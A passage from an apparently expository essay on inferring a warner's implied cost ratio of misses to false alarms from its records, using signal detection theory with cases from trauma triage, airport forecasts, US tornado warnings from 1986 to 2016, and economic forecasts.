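| Original | 80% | 6.3% | 2.4 | 0.11 | 8.4 |
| More cautious | 62% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| With the dog | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.23 | 3.3 |

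Caution raises the boy's threshold without changing his detection quality. The dog improves the quality, but the implied threshold also rises because the boy uses all of the improvement to reduce false alarms. If he still thought a miss 8.4 times as bad as a false alarm, he should have used some of it to catch more wolves, which would have given a hit rate of about 88% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. A warning service that aims for a fixed hit rate would therefore appear to care less and less about misses as its instruments improved.

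When the spreads are unequal, a change in caution can look like a change in quality on the diagram. Brooks calls z(H) − z(F) the "local separation" because it then varies along the ROC. He works through examples in which one curve's spread is half or twice the other's. If s were 0.5 and the boy cut his false-alarm rate to 2% through caution alone, his apparent quality would drop from 2.4 to 1.8. An analyst who assumed equal spreads would conclude that the boy had become worse at noticing wolves.

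### Emergency physicians

Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, proposed using signal detection theory to show doctors the values their decisions imply. His "benefits–harms ratio" compares a doctor's β with the β that would minimise the number of errors, (1 − f)/f. He applied the method to 28 emergency physicians deciding which injured patients to send to a trauma centre, and found ratios from 16 to 45 across the middle 90% of the distribution. Patients with the same injuries could therefore receive quite different treatment depending on which doctor they saw.

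Herzog's wording leaves the direction of the ratio unclear. Dividing β by (1 − f)/f gives 1/K, but the ratio's name suggests the benefit of catching a severe injury divided by the harm of a needless transfer, which is K. K is more plausible, because if the ratio were 1/K, the doctors would regard a needless transfer as at least 16 times as bad as failing to transfer a severely injured patient.

The physicians came from a study by Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2014), *Validating a vignette-based instrument to study physician decision making in trauma triage*, which tested whether written cases can predict what doctors do at work. The researchers recruited the 28 from hospitals whose medical records they could see, then compared how often each doctor made two errors in the written cases and in practice: failing to transfer severely injured patients and transferring patients with minor injuries.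 They found essentially no correlation for either error (r = −0.17 and −0.03). A miss weight estimated from a doctor's answers to written cases may therefore be a poor predictor of the same doctor's behaviour in a hospital.

In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (2026), Mohan, Switzer and colleagues tried again with an online simulation of a busy emergency department. They describe a doctor's decision threshold as a revealed preference between the two errors. For the 38 doctors with usable hospital records, thresholds in the simulation and in practice correlated at only 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51). The researchers suggest that the small sample or the simplified simulation may explain the weak correlation.

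Their averages also show how much the base rate matters. In the simulation, half of the trauma cases were severe, and the doctors transferred 84% of the severe cases and 37% of the minor ones. In practice, the median doctor transferred 2 of the 9 severely injured patients they saw in a year and 15 of the 579 patients with minor injuries. Mohan and colleagues interpret the thresholds as a tendency to transfer too many patients in the simulation and a reluctance to transfer them in practice.

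Converting these figures into miss weights with the equal-spread formulas reverses the impression, giving a K of about 1.6 in the simulation and 13 in practice. The practice figure is rough because the medians need not belong to the same doctor. Severe injuries made up only about 1.5% of the injuries these doctors treated, so even a doctor who greatly feared missing one would need strong evidence before ordering a transfer. The doctors may not have realised that severe cases were so much more common in the simulation. If they expected the 1.5% they were used to, their decisions there would imply a K of about 100. The f in the formula must be the base rate the warner believes, but the record contains only the actual one.

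### An airline that supplied its costs

None of these estimates comes with an independent statement of what the errors cost. One is available for airport forecasts, because an airline can price both errors. If a forecaster predicts fog or low cloud at the destination, the aircraft carries enough fuel to reach another airport. A false alarm makes the airline pay to carry fuel the flight didn't need, and a miss can leave an arriving aircraft without enough fuel to wait or divert as planned.

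Keith and Mason (2002), in *The value in probabilities for aerodrome forecasts*, describe a trial they ran with forecasters in Townsville, Melbourne and Sydney. With each routine yes-or-no forecast, the forecasters also gave their confidence, to the nearest 10%, that conditions would be below the minimum at five times from 1 to 18 hours ahead. This gave 11 possible cut-offs, from 0% to 100%, each with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. When Keith and Mason plotted z(H) against z(F), the points lay close to a straight line, as the bell-curve model predicts. They call this proof that the evidence follows normal distributions, but it is better described as a test that the model passed. A single operating point would not have allowed that test. *Optimization of value of aerodrome forecasts* (Keith, 2003), a later article on the trial, also reports a close fit.

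Qantas supplied costs for a flight from Singapore to Melbourne. A false alarm cost $1,390 and a miss cost $10,535, not counting expenses that the airline would have paid even with a correct warning. The stated miss weight, K, is therefore 10,535/1,390, or 7.6, and the best threshold is 0.117. Keith and Mason estimated from the Melbourne forecasters' hit and false-alarm rates that the forecasters were predicting bad conditions once the probability reached about 0.02. That threshold implies a K of 49, more than six times the airline's figure.

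With a d′ of 2.1 and a base rate of 2%, Keith and Mason calculated that forecast errors cost an average of $231 per flight at the forecasters' threshold and would cost $128 at the airline's. On the same assumptions, moving to the airline's threshold would cut the hit rate from about 85% to 56%, but the airline would still save money because the false-alarm rate would fall from 15% to less than 3%. Keith and Mason attribute the forecasters' low threshold to how they perceived the consequences of a missed event.

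The forecasters' threshold equals the base rate, so β is 1. Forecasters with no special fear of misses could also have produced this threshold if they ignored how rare bad conditions were and predicted them whenever the evidence fitted bad conditions better than good ones.

The forecasters also served other flights. For a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, Keith and Mason give a best threshold of 0.008, which corresponds to a K of 124. The forecasters' implied K of 49 lies between the two flights' values, so it could be a compromise between users with very different needs. A fair check would compare it with the costs of everyone who relied on the forecast. A check closer to this is possible, at least for airlines. *An experiment to measure the value of statistical probability forecasts for airports* used American Airlines' operating costs to derive a separate threshold for each of 18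 daily flights, covering about 7,500 flights over 14 months.

Even forecasters who adopted an airline's costs exactly might not appear to have done so, because forecasters in the trial tended to overestimate the chance of bad conditions. Keith and Mason calculated that, if told to use a threshold of 0.117, these forecasters would in effect act at about 0.07. An outsider working from their record would then infer a K of about 13, although the forecasters would be applying the airline's 7.6.

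## The case of US tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has a database of its tornado warnings dating to 1986. Forecasters in more than 120 local offices decide, storm by storm, whether to issue a warning. Keene, Schlatter and colleagues report in *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance Related to Tornadic Events* that a typical warning covers about 600 square miles and lasts 30 to 60 minutes.

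In a 2004 article, Brooks applied signal detection theory to US tornado warnings from 1986 to 2002. Meteorologists were then debating whether a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm ratio of 50% was a reasonable goal. According to Keene and colleagues, Brooks concluded that the warnings were not good enough for forecasters to cut the false-alarm ratio significantly without also losing a significant share of their hits. Eight years later, forecasters appear to have made roughly that trade, lowering both the false-alarm ratio and the hit rate.

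Brooks and Correia used a longer record, from 1986 to 2016, to look for what the organisation "implicitly values". Official policy sets only loose limits on the size and duration of warnings, so much depends on the habits of local offices. They therefore studied routine warnings as a whole, rather than a few famous disasters or individual forecasters' decisions.

### Which warnings count as hits

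A forecaster may warn before a tornado forms, warn while it is on the ground, or never warn. The first is clearly a hit and the last clearly a miss. Until October 2007, the Weather Service also counted the late warnings as hits. Brooks and Correia point out that under this rule, a service that warned of every tornado just after it formed would have a perfect hit rate without giving anyone advance notice.

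In October 2007, the Weather Service stopped warning whole counties and began drawing warning areas around individual storms. It also redefined the official hit rate as the average share of each tornado's duration that a warning covered. A 20-minute tornado with a warning for the last 10 minutes now scored 50%. To compare the two eras, Brooks and Correia counted a hit only when the warning came before the tornado, instead of using the old or new official definition. The table shows their annual figures averaged over four periods.

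| Period | Warned before the tornado | Warned during it | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–89 | 24% | 8% | 68% |
| 1995–98 | 53% | 8% | 39% |
| 2008–11 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| 2013–16 | 51% | 13% | 37% |

### The rise from a quarter to two thirds

The share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from about a quarter in the late 1980s to about two thirds in the early 2000s, then stayed near that level until 2011. The false-alarm ratio fell only slowly over the same years. When forecasters did warn in advance, they gave an average of 18.8 minutes' notice, with no significant trend. The official average lead time rose only because it counted tornadoes without an advance warning as zero minutes, and their share fell.

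Brooks and Correia divide the rise into three stages. In the early 1990s the evidence improved, most likely because the Weather Service was installing a national network of Doppler radars. In the late 1990s the quality of the evidence stayed the same, but forecasters lowered their threshold for warning. In the early 2000s the evidence improved again.

Some of the apparent progress may have come from better record-keeping. The Weather Service relies on witnesses to confirm tornadoes, and Keene and colleagues note that it can miss some where few people live. Staff also have more reason to search for a tornado where they expected one. If they find a weak tornado inside a warned area, the warning counts as a hit instead of a false alarm, while an equally weak tornado outside the warned area may go unrecorded and so never count as a miss.

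### The change in 2012

From 2012, forecasters raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Brooks and Correia (2016), in *Warnings (Tornado) Facts*, report that the hit rate fell by about 15 percentage points and the false-alarm ratio by about 6. The annual figures in their later article show that most of the drop in the hit rate did not come until 2013. The rate was 62.5% in 2012, higher than in 2009, then fell to 53% and stayed between 47% and 53% through 2016.

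Brooks and Correia find that the quality of the evidence (d′) stayed about the same while the threshold for warning rose. If forecasters had only become worse at recognising tornadoes, they should have missed more of them without raising fewer false alarms. Under the paper's model, at the quality of 2008 to 2011, the hit rate would fall by about two points for every point taken off the false-alarm ratio, and it actually fell by about two and a half.

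They connect the higher threshold to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. They infer this link from timing and cite no instruction telling forecasters to demand stronger evidence. The comparison with severe thunderstorm warnings is more informative, because there was no similar pressure to reduce false alarms in those warnings and their performance barely changed in 2012. A general decline in the Weather Service's forecasting would probably have affected both kinds of warning.

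Differences in the tornadoes can't explain much of the change either. There were fewer tornadoes after 2011, but their mix of strengths and time on the ground were similar. Brooks and Correia calculate that the change in strengths accounts for less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate. Forecasters also tend to miss fewer tornadoes and raise fewer false alarms on days with large outbreaks, so having fewer outbreaks should have increased both kinds of error, but the false-alarm ratio fell.

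Late warnings are another sign that forecasters were waiting for stronger evidence. From 2012 to 2016, an average of 12.4% of tornadoes were already on the ground when the warning came, almost 40% above the earlier trend.

NBC Philadelphia listed other possible causes of the decline, including the retirement of experienced forecasters, a larger number of weak tornadoes, small samples and changes in how offices verify warnings. Losing experienced staff should have reduced d′, and the mix of weak and strong tornadoes hardly changed. Chance is also unlikely, because the hit rate in the worst year from 2008 to 2011 was 61%, well above the rate in the best year from 2013 to 2016. A change in verification is harder to rule out. Brooks and Correia report no change in the official method after storm-based warnings began, but local offices may still have differed in how hard they looked for tornadoes.

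### Shorter warnings

In 2012 the default length of a warning also fell from 45 minutes to 30. Average duration dropped about 4 minutes below its long-term trend, as much as it had fallen over the previous 23 years. (Brooks and Correia wrote in 2016 that there was no official change in warning procedures at this time, so the new default may have been practice rather than policy.) If a tornado forms 35 minutes after the forecaster issues a warning, a 45-minute warning counts as a hit, but a 30-minute warning has already expired.

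Brooks and Correia accept that shorter warnings reduced both the hit rate and the lead time, but they consider the higher threshold more important. They don't estimate how much of the fall each change caused. Two patterns support their ranking.

- **The false-alarm ratio fell.** Ending a warning early can turn a hit into a false alarm, but it can't turn a false alarm into a hit. Shorter warnings alone should therefore have raised the ratio, unless forecasters often replaced one long warning with several short ones that all proved correct.
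- **Weak tornadoes account for most of the lost hits.** The lead time fell by a similar amount for tornadoes of every strength, as one would expect if all warnings became shorter. The hit rate fell mainly for tornadoes in the lowest two of the six damage categories, which probably give forecasters the weakest evidence and so are the first that a higher threshold would exclude.

The second pattern also affects what we can infer about forecasters' values from the record. The hit rate counts every tornado equally, but forecasters were mostly giving up advance warnings of weak ones. They may have become less willing to accept false alarms to catch weak tornadoes while caring as much as before about deadly ones.

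### Filling in the missing cell

Brooks and Correia give no figure for K. We can estimate one with the equal-spread formulas, but they require the false-alarm rate, which we can't calculate from the Weather Service's records. As Keene and colleagues note, nobody counts the occasions when forecasters gave no warning and no tornado came.

It isn't obvious how to count the times a forecaster was right not to warn. A forecaster can issue a warning at any moment, so a quiet afternoon could count as one such time or hundreds. Meteorologists have proposed counting a decision every 10 minutes while radar shows storm tops above 40,000 feet, or dividing the country into a grid and counting each square once an hour. These methods would give very different totals for the same afternoon.

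Brooks dealt with the problem by setting aside the trivially easy cases and assuming that a tornado occurs in one tenth of the rest, a base rate f of 0.1. Brooks and Correia use the same value and call it arbitrary, but they say that curves fitted to several years of data make values as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2 unlikely.

The table applies this assumption to 1,000 difficult cases, of which 100 produce a tornado. Each hit rate is the average for its period. Brooks and Correia plot the annual false-alarm ratios without listing them, so the table uses their approximate figure of 0.75 for 2008 to 2011 and 0.69 for the later period, which is 0.75 minus the 0.06 fall.

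| | 2008–11 | 2013–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 66 | 51 |
| Misses | 34 | 49 |
| False alarms | 198 | 114 |
| Correct silences (from the assumed f) | 702 | 786 |
| False-alarm rate | 22% | 13% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Limits on K from the counts | 3.0 to 21 | 2.2 to 16 |
| Estimated K | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Implied threshold (t) | 12% | 18% |

On these figures, forecasters before 2012 acted as if missing a tornado was about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and afterwards about five times as bad. The limits from the counts overlap almost completely, so without the bell curves we could not say that K had changed. If the event curve were wider or narrower than the non-event curve by the same factor in both periods, both estimates would change in the same proportion, so K would still have fallen by about a third.

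K also depends on the definition of a hit. If we include warnings issued during a tornado, as the Weather Service once did, the hit rate falls from about 75% to 63% and K falls from 9.0 to 5.7. One argument for including them is that the false-alarm ratio may already treat some late warnings as correct. The two measures never match perfectly, because the hit rate is a share of tornadoes, the false-alarm ratio is a share of warnings, and one warning can cover several tornadoes. *Analysis of Variations in United States Tornado Warning Performance* (Hiers, McGovern and Brown, 2008) gave a national hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm ratio of 76%, close to the earlier figures under this definition.

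Shorter warnings have little effect on the estimate. Suppose that 7 of the 15 lost hits in the table came from warnings that expired too soon, each adding both a miss and a false alarm. Without those early expirations, there would have been 58 hits and about 107 false alarms from 2013 to 2016. K would then be 4.6 instead of 4.7, while d′ would rise from 1.2 to 1.4, so the shorter warnings would mostly have hidden an improvement in quality.

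### A comparison that does not need the base rate

We can also compare the two periods without choosing a value for f. For every 100 tornadoes, forecasters in the later period had 15 fewer hits and about 84 fewer false alarms than in the earlier one, or 5.6 fewer false alarms for each hit lost. If they could have chosen either combination in either period, their choices imply that K was at least 5.6 before 2012 and at most 5.6 afterwards.

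This argument doesn't assume bell curves either, but it does assume that the quality of the evidence and the mix of difficult cases stayed the same. The shorter warnings are a problem because, if some of the lost hits came from warnings that expired too soon, forecasters lost fewer than 15 hits by raising their threshold, and they may no longer have been able to achieve the old combination.

### Objections to the assumed base rate

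Two objections to Brooks's method appeared in the same journal the year after his 2004 article. The first was that his conclusions depend on f, and he had not shown how sensitive they are to it. The second was that f itself may have changed. Forecasters first decide whether a situation is difficult enough to think about, then whether to warn. Brooks gave no objective test for the first decision, so an apparent change in the warning threshold could really be a change in which cases count as difficult.

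The list of Brooks's journal publications up to November 2014 from NOAA (2014), the Weather Service's parent agency, includes no reply. He addressed the first objection in a 2020 talk, saying that the ambiguity between f and d′ raises quantitative problems but not qualitative ones. Repeating the calculation with other base rates mostly supports him.

| Assumed base rate (f) | d′, 2008–11 | d′, 2013–16 | K, 2008–11 | K, 2013–16 |
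|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

K falls in every row, so the direction of the change doesn't depend on f as long as f stays constant. The size of the fall does depend on f, and the level of K depends on it even more. An outsider who knew only that f was between 0.05 and 0.2 could put the earlier K anywhere from 4.4 to 9.4. The finding that quality stayed the same is less secure than the fall in K, because d′ drops slightly with f at 0.05 and rises by about 40% with f at 0.2.

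The second objection is harder to answer. If f fell from 0.2 to 0.05 between the two periods, K would appear to rise from 4.4 to 5.7, and we would conclude that forecasters had become more worried about misses. Such a fall is plausible because there were fewer tornadoes after 2011, while forecasters may have had almost as many threatening storms to consider.

But a change in f alone can't explain why both the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio fell after 2012. If the base rate halves from 0.1 to 0.05, a forecaster with the earlier d′ and K should warn less often, and the hit rate falls from 66% to 41%. The false-alarm ratio rises from 75% to 79%, because the storms that do prompt a warning are less likely to produce a tornado. Raising the base rate increases the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm ratio.

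K could therefore have stayed constant only if the quality of the evidence improved while f fell. The size of these changes depends on where f began. If f began at 0.1, it would have to fall to about 0.012 and d′ would have to rise from 1.2 to 2.2, which is hard to believe over a few years. If f began at 0.2, it would have to fall only to 0.12, with d′ rising from 0.4 to 1.0. That is still a large improvement, but the objection can't be dismissed if the original base rate was as high as 0.2.

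The objection has more force over longer periods. Doppler radar arrived between 1989 and 2008 and must have changed which storms forecasters found difficult, so there is little reason to think that f was the same before and after. If we still assume an f of 0.1 and a false-alarm ratio of 0.75 for 1986 to 1989 as well, K is about 4.3, well below the 7.3 of 2008 to 2011. That would mean the change in 2012 undid most of a long increase in how heavily the Weather Service weighed misses.

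Base rates can also differ between groups of warnings from the same years. The Storm Prediction Center, a national office of the Weather Service, issues a tornado watch when conditions over a wide area favour tornadoes, often hours before any local warning. Keene and colleagues compared warnings from 1997 to 2007 and found that the hit rate was 33 percentage points higher under a tornado watch than without one, and the false-alarm ratio was 8 points lower. They used Brooks's assumption of 0.1 and said the difference was equivalent to 20 years of improvement in warnings.

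A difference in base rates could produce almost the same pattern. Suppose a forecaster has a d′ of 1.2 and a K of 7.3 everywhere, but a tornado occurs in 15% of the difficult cases under a watch and 5% of those without one. The hit rate would be 38 percentage points higher under a watch and the false-alarm ratio 7 points lower. Watches may also help forecasters interpret radar, but the counts alone can't separate this benefit from the effect of a higher base rate.

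### Later records

Brooks and Correia's most recent annual hit rate is for 2016, when forecasters warned of 50% of tornadoes in advance and another 14% while the tornado was on the ground. The other 36% had no warning. In *NWS Tornado Warnings* (2019), Kennedy, Brooks and Correia also found significant falls in the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio starting in 2012, using regional data up to 2017. In his 2020 talk, Brooks plotted 2012 to 2019 as a single period.

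In a later paper, *Comparing probabilistic and dichotomous forecasts of hazardous events on a consistent basis*, Brooks (2023) treats each yes-or-no warning as the result of comparing a probability with a threshold. He builds simple models of those probabilities and finds that, with suitable thresholds, they can mimic the performance of US tornado warnings over time.

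## Records that show the evidence behind each decision

The tornado database shows when forecasters warned and what followed, but not how likely they thought a tornado was in each case, so estimating K from it requires bell curves and an assumed base rate. An analyst can do without both if the record includes the probability of the event in each case. The warner might supply that probability, as the Australian airport forecasters did when they gave their confidence with each forecast, or the analyst might estimate it from similar cases.

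### Limits from a single decision

Suppose the shepherd boy correctly puts the chance of a wolf at 10% and cries wolf. His threshold is then at most 10%, so K is at least 0.9/0.1, or 9. If he stays silent at 10%, his threshold is at least 10% and K is at most 9. One decision limits K on only one side, but several decisions can narrow its range from both sides, as long as the boy keeps the same threshold.

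| Chance of a wolf | Decision | Limit on K |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Silence | At most 49 |
| 6% | Silence | At most 15.7 |
| 8% | Silence | At most 11.5 |
| 12% | Alarm | At least 7.3 |
| 25% | Alarm | At least 3 |
| 70% | Alarm | At least 0.4 |

The threshold lies between 8%, the highest probability at which he stayed silent, and 12%, the lowest at which he raised the alarm. K is therefore between 7.3 and 11.5, and the other four decisions don't narrow this range.

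The table doesn't show whether a wolf came, because once the analyst has the probability for a given night, that night's outcome doesn't affect the threshold. This is useful when the event is rare or, like a catastrophe from AI, has never happened. The analyst may still need the outcomes of many other nights to estimate the probability.

How much we can learn from a warner's decisions depends on which cases it faced. The invented warners C and D had identical counts but thresholds of 5% and 30%. C raised its alarms at probabilities of 10% and 70%, so its K is at least 9. D raised all its alarms at 40%, so its K is at least 1.5, which we already knew from the counts. D faced no cases between about 1% and 40%, so we can't tell what it would have done there.

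The limits are also only as precise as the probabilities. The airport forecasters rounded their confidence to the nearest 10%, so a stated 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%. If a forecaster predicts bad conditions at a stated 10%, we can infer only that K is at least 5.7. The threshold of about 2% that Keith and Mason estimated for Melbourne falls in the lowest category, so we can't locate it from the stated figures.

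Real decisions may also contradict each other. If the boy cries wolf at 9% one night and stays silent at 14% on another, the first decision implies a K of at least 10.1 and the second a K of at most 6.1. Either his threshold changed or at least one of the probabilities isn't the one he acted on.

### How many decisions the analyst needs

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, calculated how quickly such limits tighten. They extended inverse decision theory, which Swartz and colleagues applied to cervical screening, to records that show the evidence in each case. Their loss parameter is the alarm threshold t.

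They assume that the analyst knows the true probability in every case and that the decision maker acts on it. The analyst chooses any threshold that fits all the decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is within ε of the truth once the number of decisions reaches

ln(2/δ)/(pε),

where p is the density of cases near the threshold. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p would be 1.

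The formula follows from the chance of seeing no borderline cases.

1. The estimate can be more than ε too high only if no case had a probability between t and t + ε. The warner would have raised an alarm in such a case, which would have ruled out any higher threshold.
2. At least a share pε of all cases falls in that band. The chance that n cases all fall outside it is at most (1 − pε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−pεn).
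3. The same is true of the band just below t, so the chance that either band is empty is at most 2exp(−pεn).
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a warner's true threshold is 10% and we want to be 95% sure of estimating it to within two percentage points. If p is 1, we need about 184 decisions (ln(40)/0.02) to place K between 7.3 and 11.5. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, we need about 1,840.

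Halving the error takes only twice as many decisions, whereas halving the error in an average usually takes four times as many. This is because the warner's choice switches abruptly at the threshold, so the analyst needs just one case close to it on each side. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, although the constant factor is less certain. In the example, their lower limit is about 14 decisions, far below the 184 that are guaranteed to be enough.

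Low thresholds require more data, because a small change in t makes a large difference to K. The table applies the formula with p = 1 and a 95% chance of estimating K to within about 10%.

| Threshold | K | Precision needed in t (percentage points) | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 148 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 410 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 | 3,700 |

If the right decision is always obvious, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who might have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. People would disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh the two, so uncertainty makes their preferences easier to infer.

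Better evidence makes a warner's threshold harder to infer. As its instruments improve, more of its probabilities move towards 0 or 100% and fewer cases fall near the threshold. Skilled warners' thresholds were also the hardest to infer from their counts, and seeing the probabilities only partly solves that problem.

### Decision makers who ignore some of the evidence

A doctor in a busy emergency room might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, ignoring the electrocardiogram (ECG). Laidlaw and Russell use this example to illustrate two models of a decision maker whose decision rule is worse than the best possible one.

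In the first model, the analyst knows which evidence the doctor uses. Suppose that patients with a certain blood pressure and heart rate have a 12% chance of a heart attack, and that the ECG would divide them into a group with a 2% chance and a group with a 40% chance. A doctor with a threshold of 10% who ignores the ECG treats both groups. An analyst who used the full medical records would see the doctor treating patients with a 2% chance and conclude that K is at least 49. An analyst who knows that the doctor ignores the ECG would use 12% instead and correctly conclude that K is at least 7.3.

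The analyst can therefore recover the threshold the same way as before, replacing the full probability with the probability given the evidence the doctor uses. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, but p is now the density of these probabilities near the threshold. The proof requires that raising the threshold never turns a non-treatment into a treatment, which holds whenever the doctor makes the best use of a fixed set of evidence.

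In the second model, the analyst doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores and must infer it from the same decisions. The doctor might use any subset of the evidence, or give some signs too much weight and others too little. The analyst looks for a combination of evidence and threshold that reproduces every decision. This can still recover the threshold, but the number of decisions needed may now grow with 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times as many. The number also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be following. If the doctor relies on only a few signs, however, it rises only with the logarithm of the number of signs in the records, so having many more signs adds little to it.

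The second model also requires, roughly, that a small change in the doctor's threshold not sharply increase the difference between the doctor's rule and the rules that other sets of evidence would produce. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case where this condition fails and the analyst can't identify the threshold.

Both models make specific assumptions about how the doctor falls short. If we know only that the doctor's average loss is close to the lowest possible, even unlimited data can't determine the threshold. Both models also assume that the doctor chooses the best cut-off for the evidence used, so neither fits the boy who doubled every probability.

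### Evidence that the outsider cannot see

The opposite problem arises when the warner knows something the analyst doesn't. Laidlaw and Russell suggest testing for discrimination directly by estimating a separate threshold for each group of people, and say this may often be more attractive than the statistical model Simoiu and colleagues used for police searches. But Laidlaw and Russell's method needs the probability behind each decision, and the traffic-stop data didn't include what each officer saw.

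Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, derive limits that allow for hidden evidence. The analyst sorts the cases into groups using whatever signs are visible. In each group, let r be the share of cases in which the event happens and q the share in which the warner raises an alarm. The threshold must then satisfy

(r − q)/(1 − q) ≤ t ≤ r/q.

If the warner's probabilities are accurate, they must average r across the group, and both limits follow from this. The probability was at least t for each alarm, so r is at least qt, which gives the upper limit. It was at most t for each silence and at most 1 for each alarm, so r is at most q + (1 − q)t, which gives the lower limit.

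The table divides the 1,000 nights of the invented record by two signs that the villagers can see for themselves.

| Visible signs | Nights | Wolves | Alarms | Limit on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tracks | 80 | 16 (20%) | 72 (90%) | At most 22% |
| Nervous sheep, no tracks | 100 | 12 (12%) | 6 (6%) | At least 6.4% |
| Neither | 820 | 22 (2.7%) | 22 (2.7%) | None |

The threshold has to satisfy the limits from every group, so K must be between 3.5 and 14.7. With only the four counts for the whole record, K could be anywhere from 1.5 to 89.

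If the villagers also know which alarms were right, they can use the counts within each group to set limits on K. These limits are never wider and may be narrower. Suppose five of the six alarms on nervous-sheep nights were right, leaving seven misses among 94 silences. Events then followed 7.4% of the silences in that group, so K is at most 12.4.

A single decision gives a valid limit on K only if the probability reflects everything the warner knew, so a group's average should not be treated as the boy's own probability. On the 820 nights without tracks or nervous sheep, the chance of a wolf was 2.7% and the boy raised 22 alarms. A villager who took 2.7% as the boy's probability at each alarm would conclude that K was at least 36, but the boy may have seen a wolf on most of those 22 nights.

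If the boy has no hidden evidence, he either always or never raises an alarm in a given group, and the formula reduces to the limits from single decisions. Lieli and Stinchcombe also show that identifying a threshold exactly in this case requires cases arbitrarily close to it on both sides. This agrees with Laidlaw and Russell's result that borderline cases determine how much the analyst can learn.

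### Forecasts of a number

Economists have tried to infer forecasters' preferences from forecasts of quantities, such as a government's budget deficit. A forecaster who thinks underestimating the deficit is worse than overestimating it has a reason to raise the forecast. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, asked whether an outsider could estimate that preference without seeing the forecaster's model.

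Their working-paper version, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), applies the method to deficit forecasts for the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). One version of the method assigns a loss of α to each unit by which the forecast is too low and 1 − α to each unit by which it is too high. The best forecast is then the number that the outcome has a probability α of falling below. If 15 of 20 deficits were below their forecasts, for example, α would be about 0.75, and the forecaster would be treating underprediction as three times as bad as overprediction (0.75/0.25).

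This estimate needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, because every forecast of a number is a borderline decision. The forecaster can always adjust the number slightly, and stops where the two kinds of error balance. Most yes-or-no alarms aren't borderline, so the corresponding share of correct alarms can't give the warner's threshold.

Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, quote the published conclusion that the estimates suggested strong asymmetries in how forecasters weighed the two kinds of error. Forecasters for some countries appeared to treat underpredicting the deficit as up to three times as bad as overpredicting it. The original estimate of α for the IMF's current-year forecasts for France was 0.54, which is close to equal weighting.

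Lieli and colleagues collected their own French data for 1980 to 2000 and estimated α at 0.45, with a standard error of 0.11. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.67, so underprediction could be from about a third as bad as overprediction to twice as bad. Twenty-one annual forecasts give only a rough estimate of α, even when all of them are borderline decisions.

Their main objection would apply even to a perfect estimate of α. α shows which point in the range of possible outcomes the forecaster reports, but many different loss functions lead to the same point. When α is 0.5, the forecaster reports the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Suppose the outcome is 1 and compare a forecast of 2 with a forecast of 0.

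- If the loss depends only on the size of the error, the two forecasts are equally bad.
- If it depends on the difference between the squares of the forecast and the outcome, the forecast of 2 is three times as bad.
- If it depends on the difference between their square roots, the forecast of 0 is about 2.4 times as bad.

All three forecasters would still report the median every time. Lieli and colleagues therefore argue that we can't infer from α whether the forecaster thinks one kind of error is worse than the other, unless we have independent reasons to think that only the size of the error matters.

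The same problem can arise with graded warnings. Lieli and Stinchcombe give an example with three possible outcomes, which could be no storm, a moderate storm and a severe storm. One forecaster thinks that confusing a moderate storm with a severe one is twice as bad as confusing no storm with a moderate one. Another thinks it is only a third as bad. Given the other losses in the example, both predict no storm when its chance is above 50%, a severe storm when its chance is above 50%, and a moderate storm otherwise, so no one could tell them apart from their records. Such pairs of loss functions are exceptional in a precise mathematical sense, but they include the loss functions behind every forecast of a median or other quantile.

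Yes-or-no alarms don't have this ambiguity. They allow only two kinds of error, and Lieli and Stinchcombe show that two loss functions always lead to the same alarms only if they have the same threshold, and therefore the same K.

A warner's alarms can reveal preferences that its stated probabilities don't. Lieli and colleagues consider a family of loss functions for which the best forecast is always the average of the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, scored as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, that average is the probability. Forecasters with the same evidence will therefore report the same number if they can choose any number between 0 and 1. If they have to report either 0 or 1, they can differ in how high the probability must be before they report 1. The threshold could be 10% for one and 80% for another. Both would report a 30% chance of a wolf, but only the first would raise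 the alarm. The most informative record would contain both the probability and the decision whether to warn.

These methods all assume that the forecaster is rational, and the usual tests may not be able to check that. Economists have often found bias in survey forecasts and concluded that the forecasters were irrational. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann show that even a slight asymmetry in how forecasters weigh errors can make the standard tests unreliable. The tests are therefore poor at distinguishing an irrational forecaster from a rational one who thinks one kind of error is worse.

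## Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

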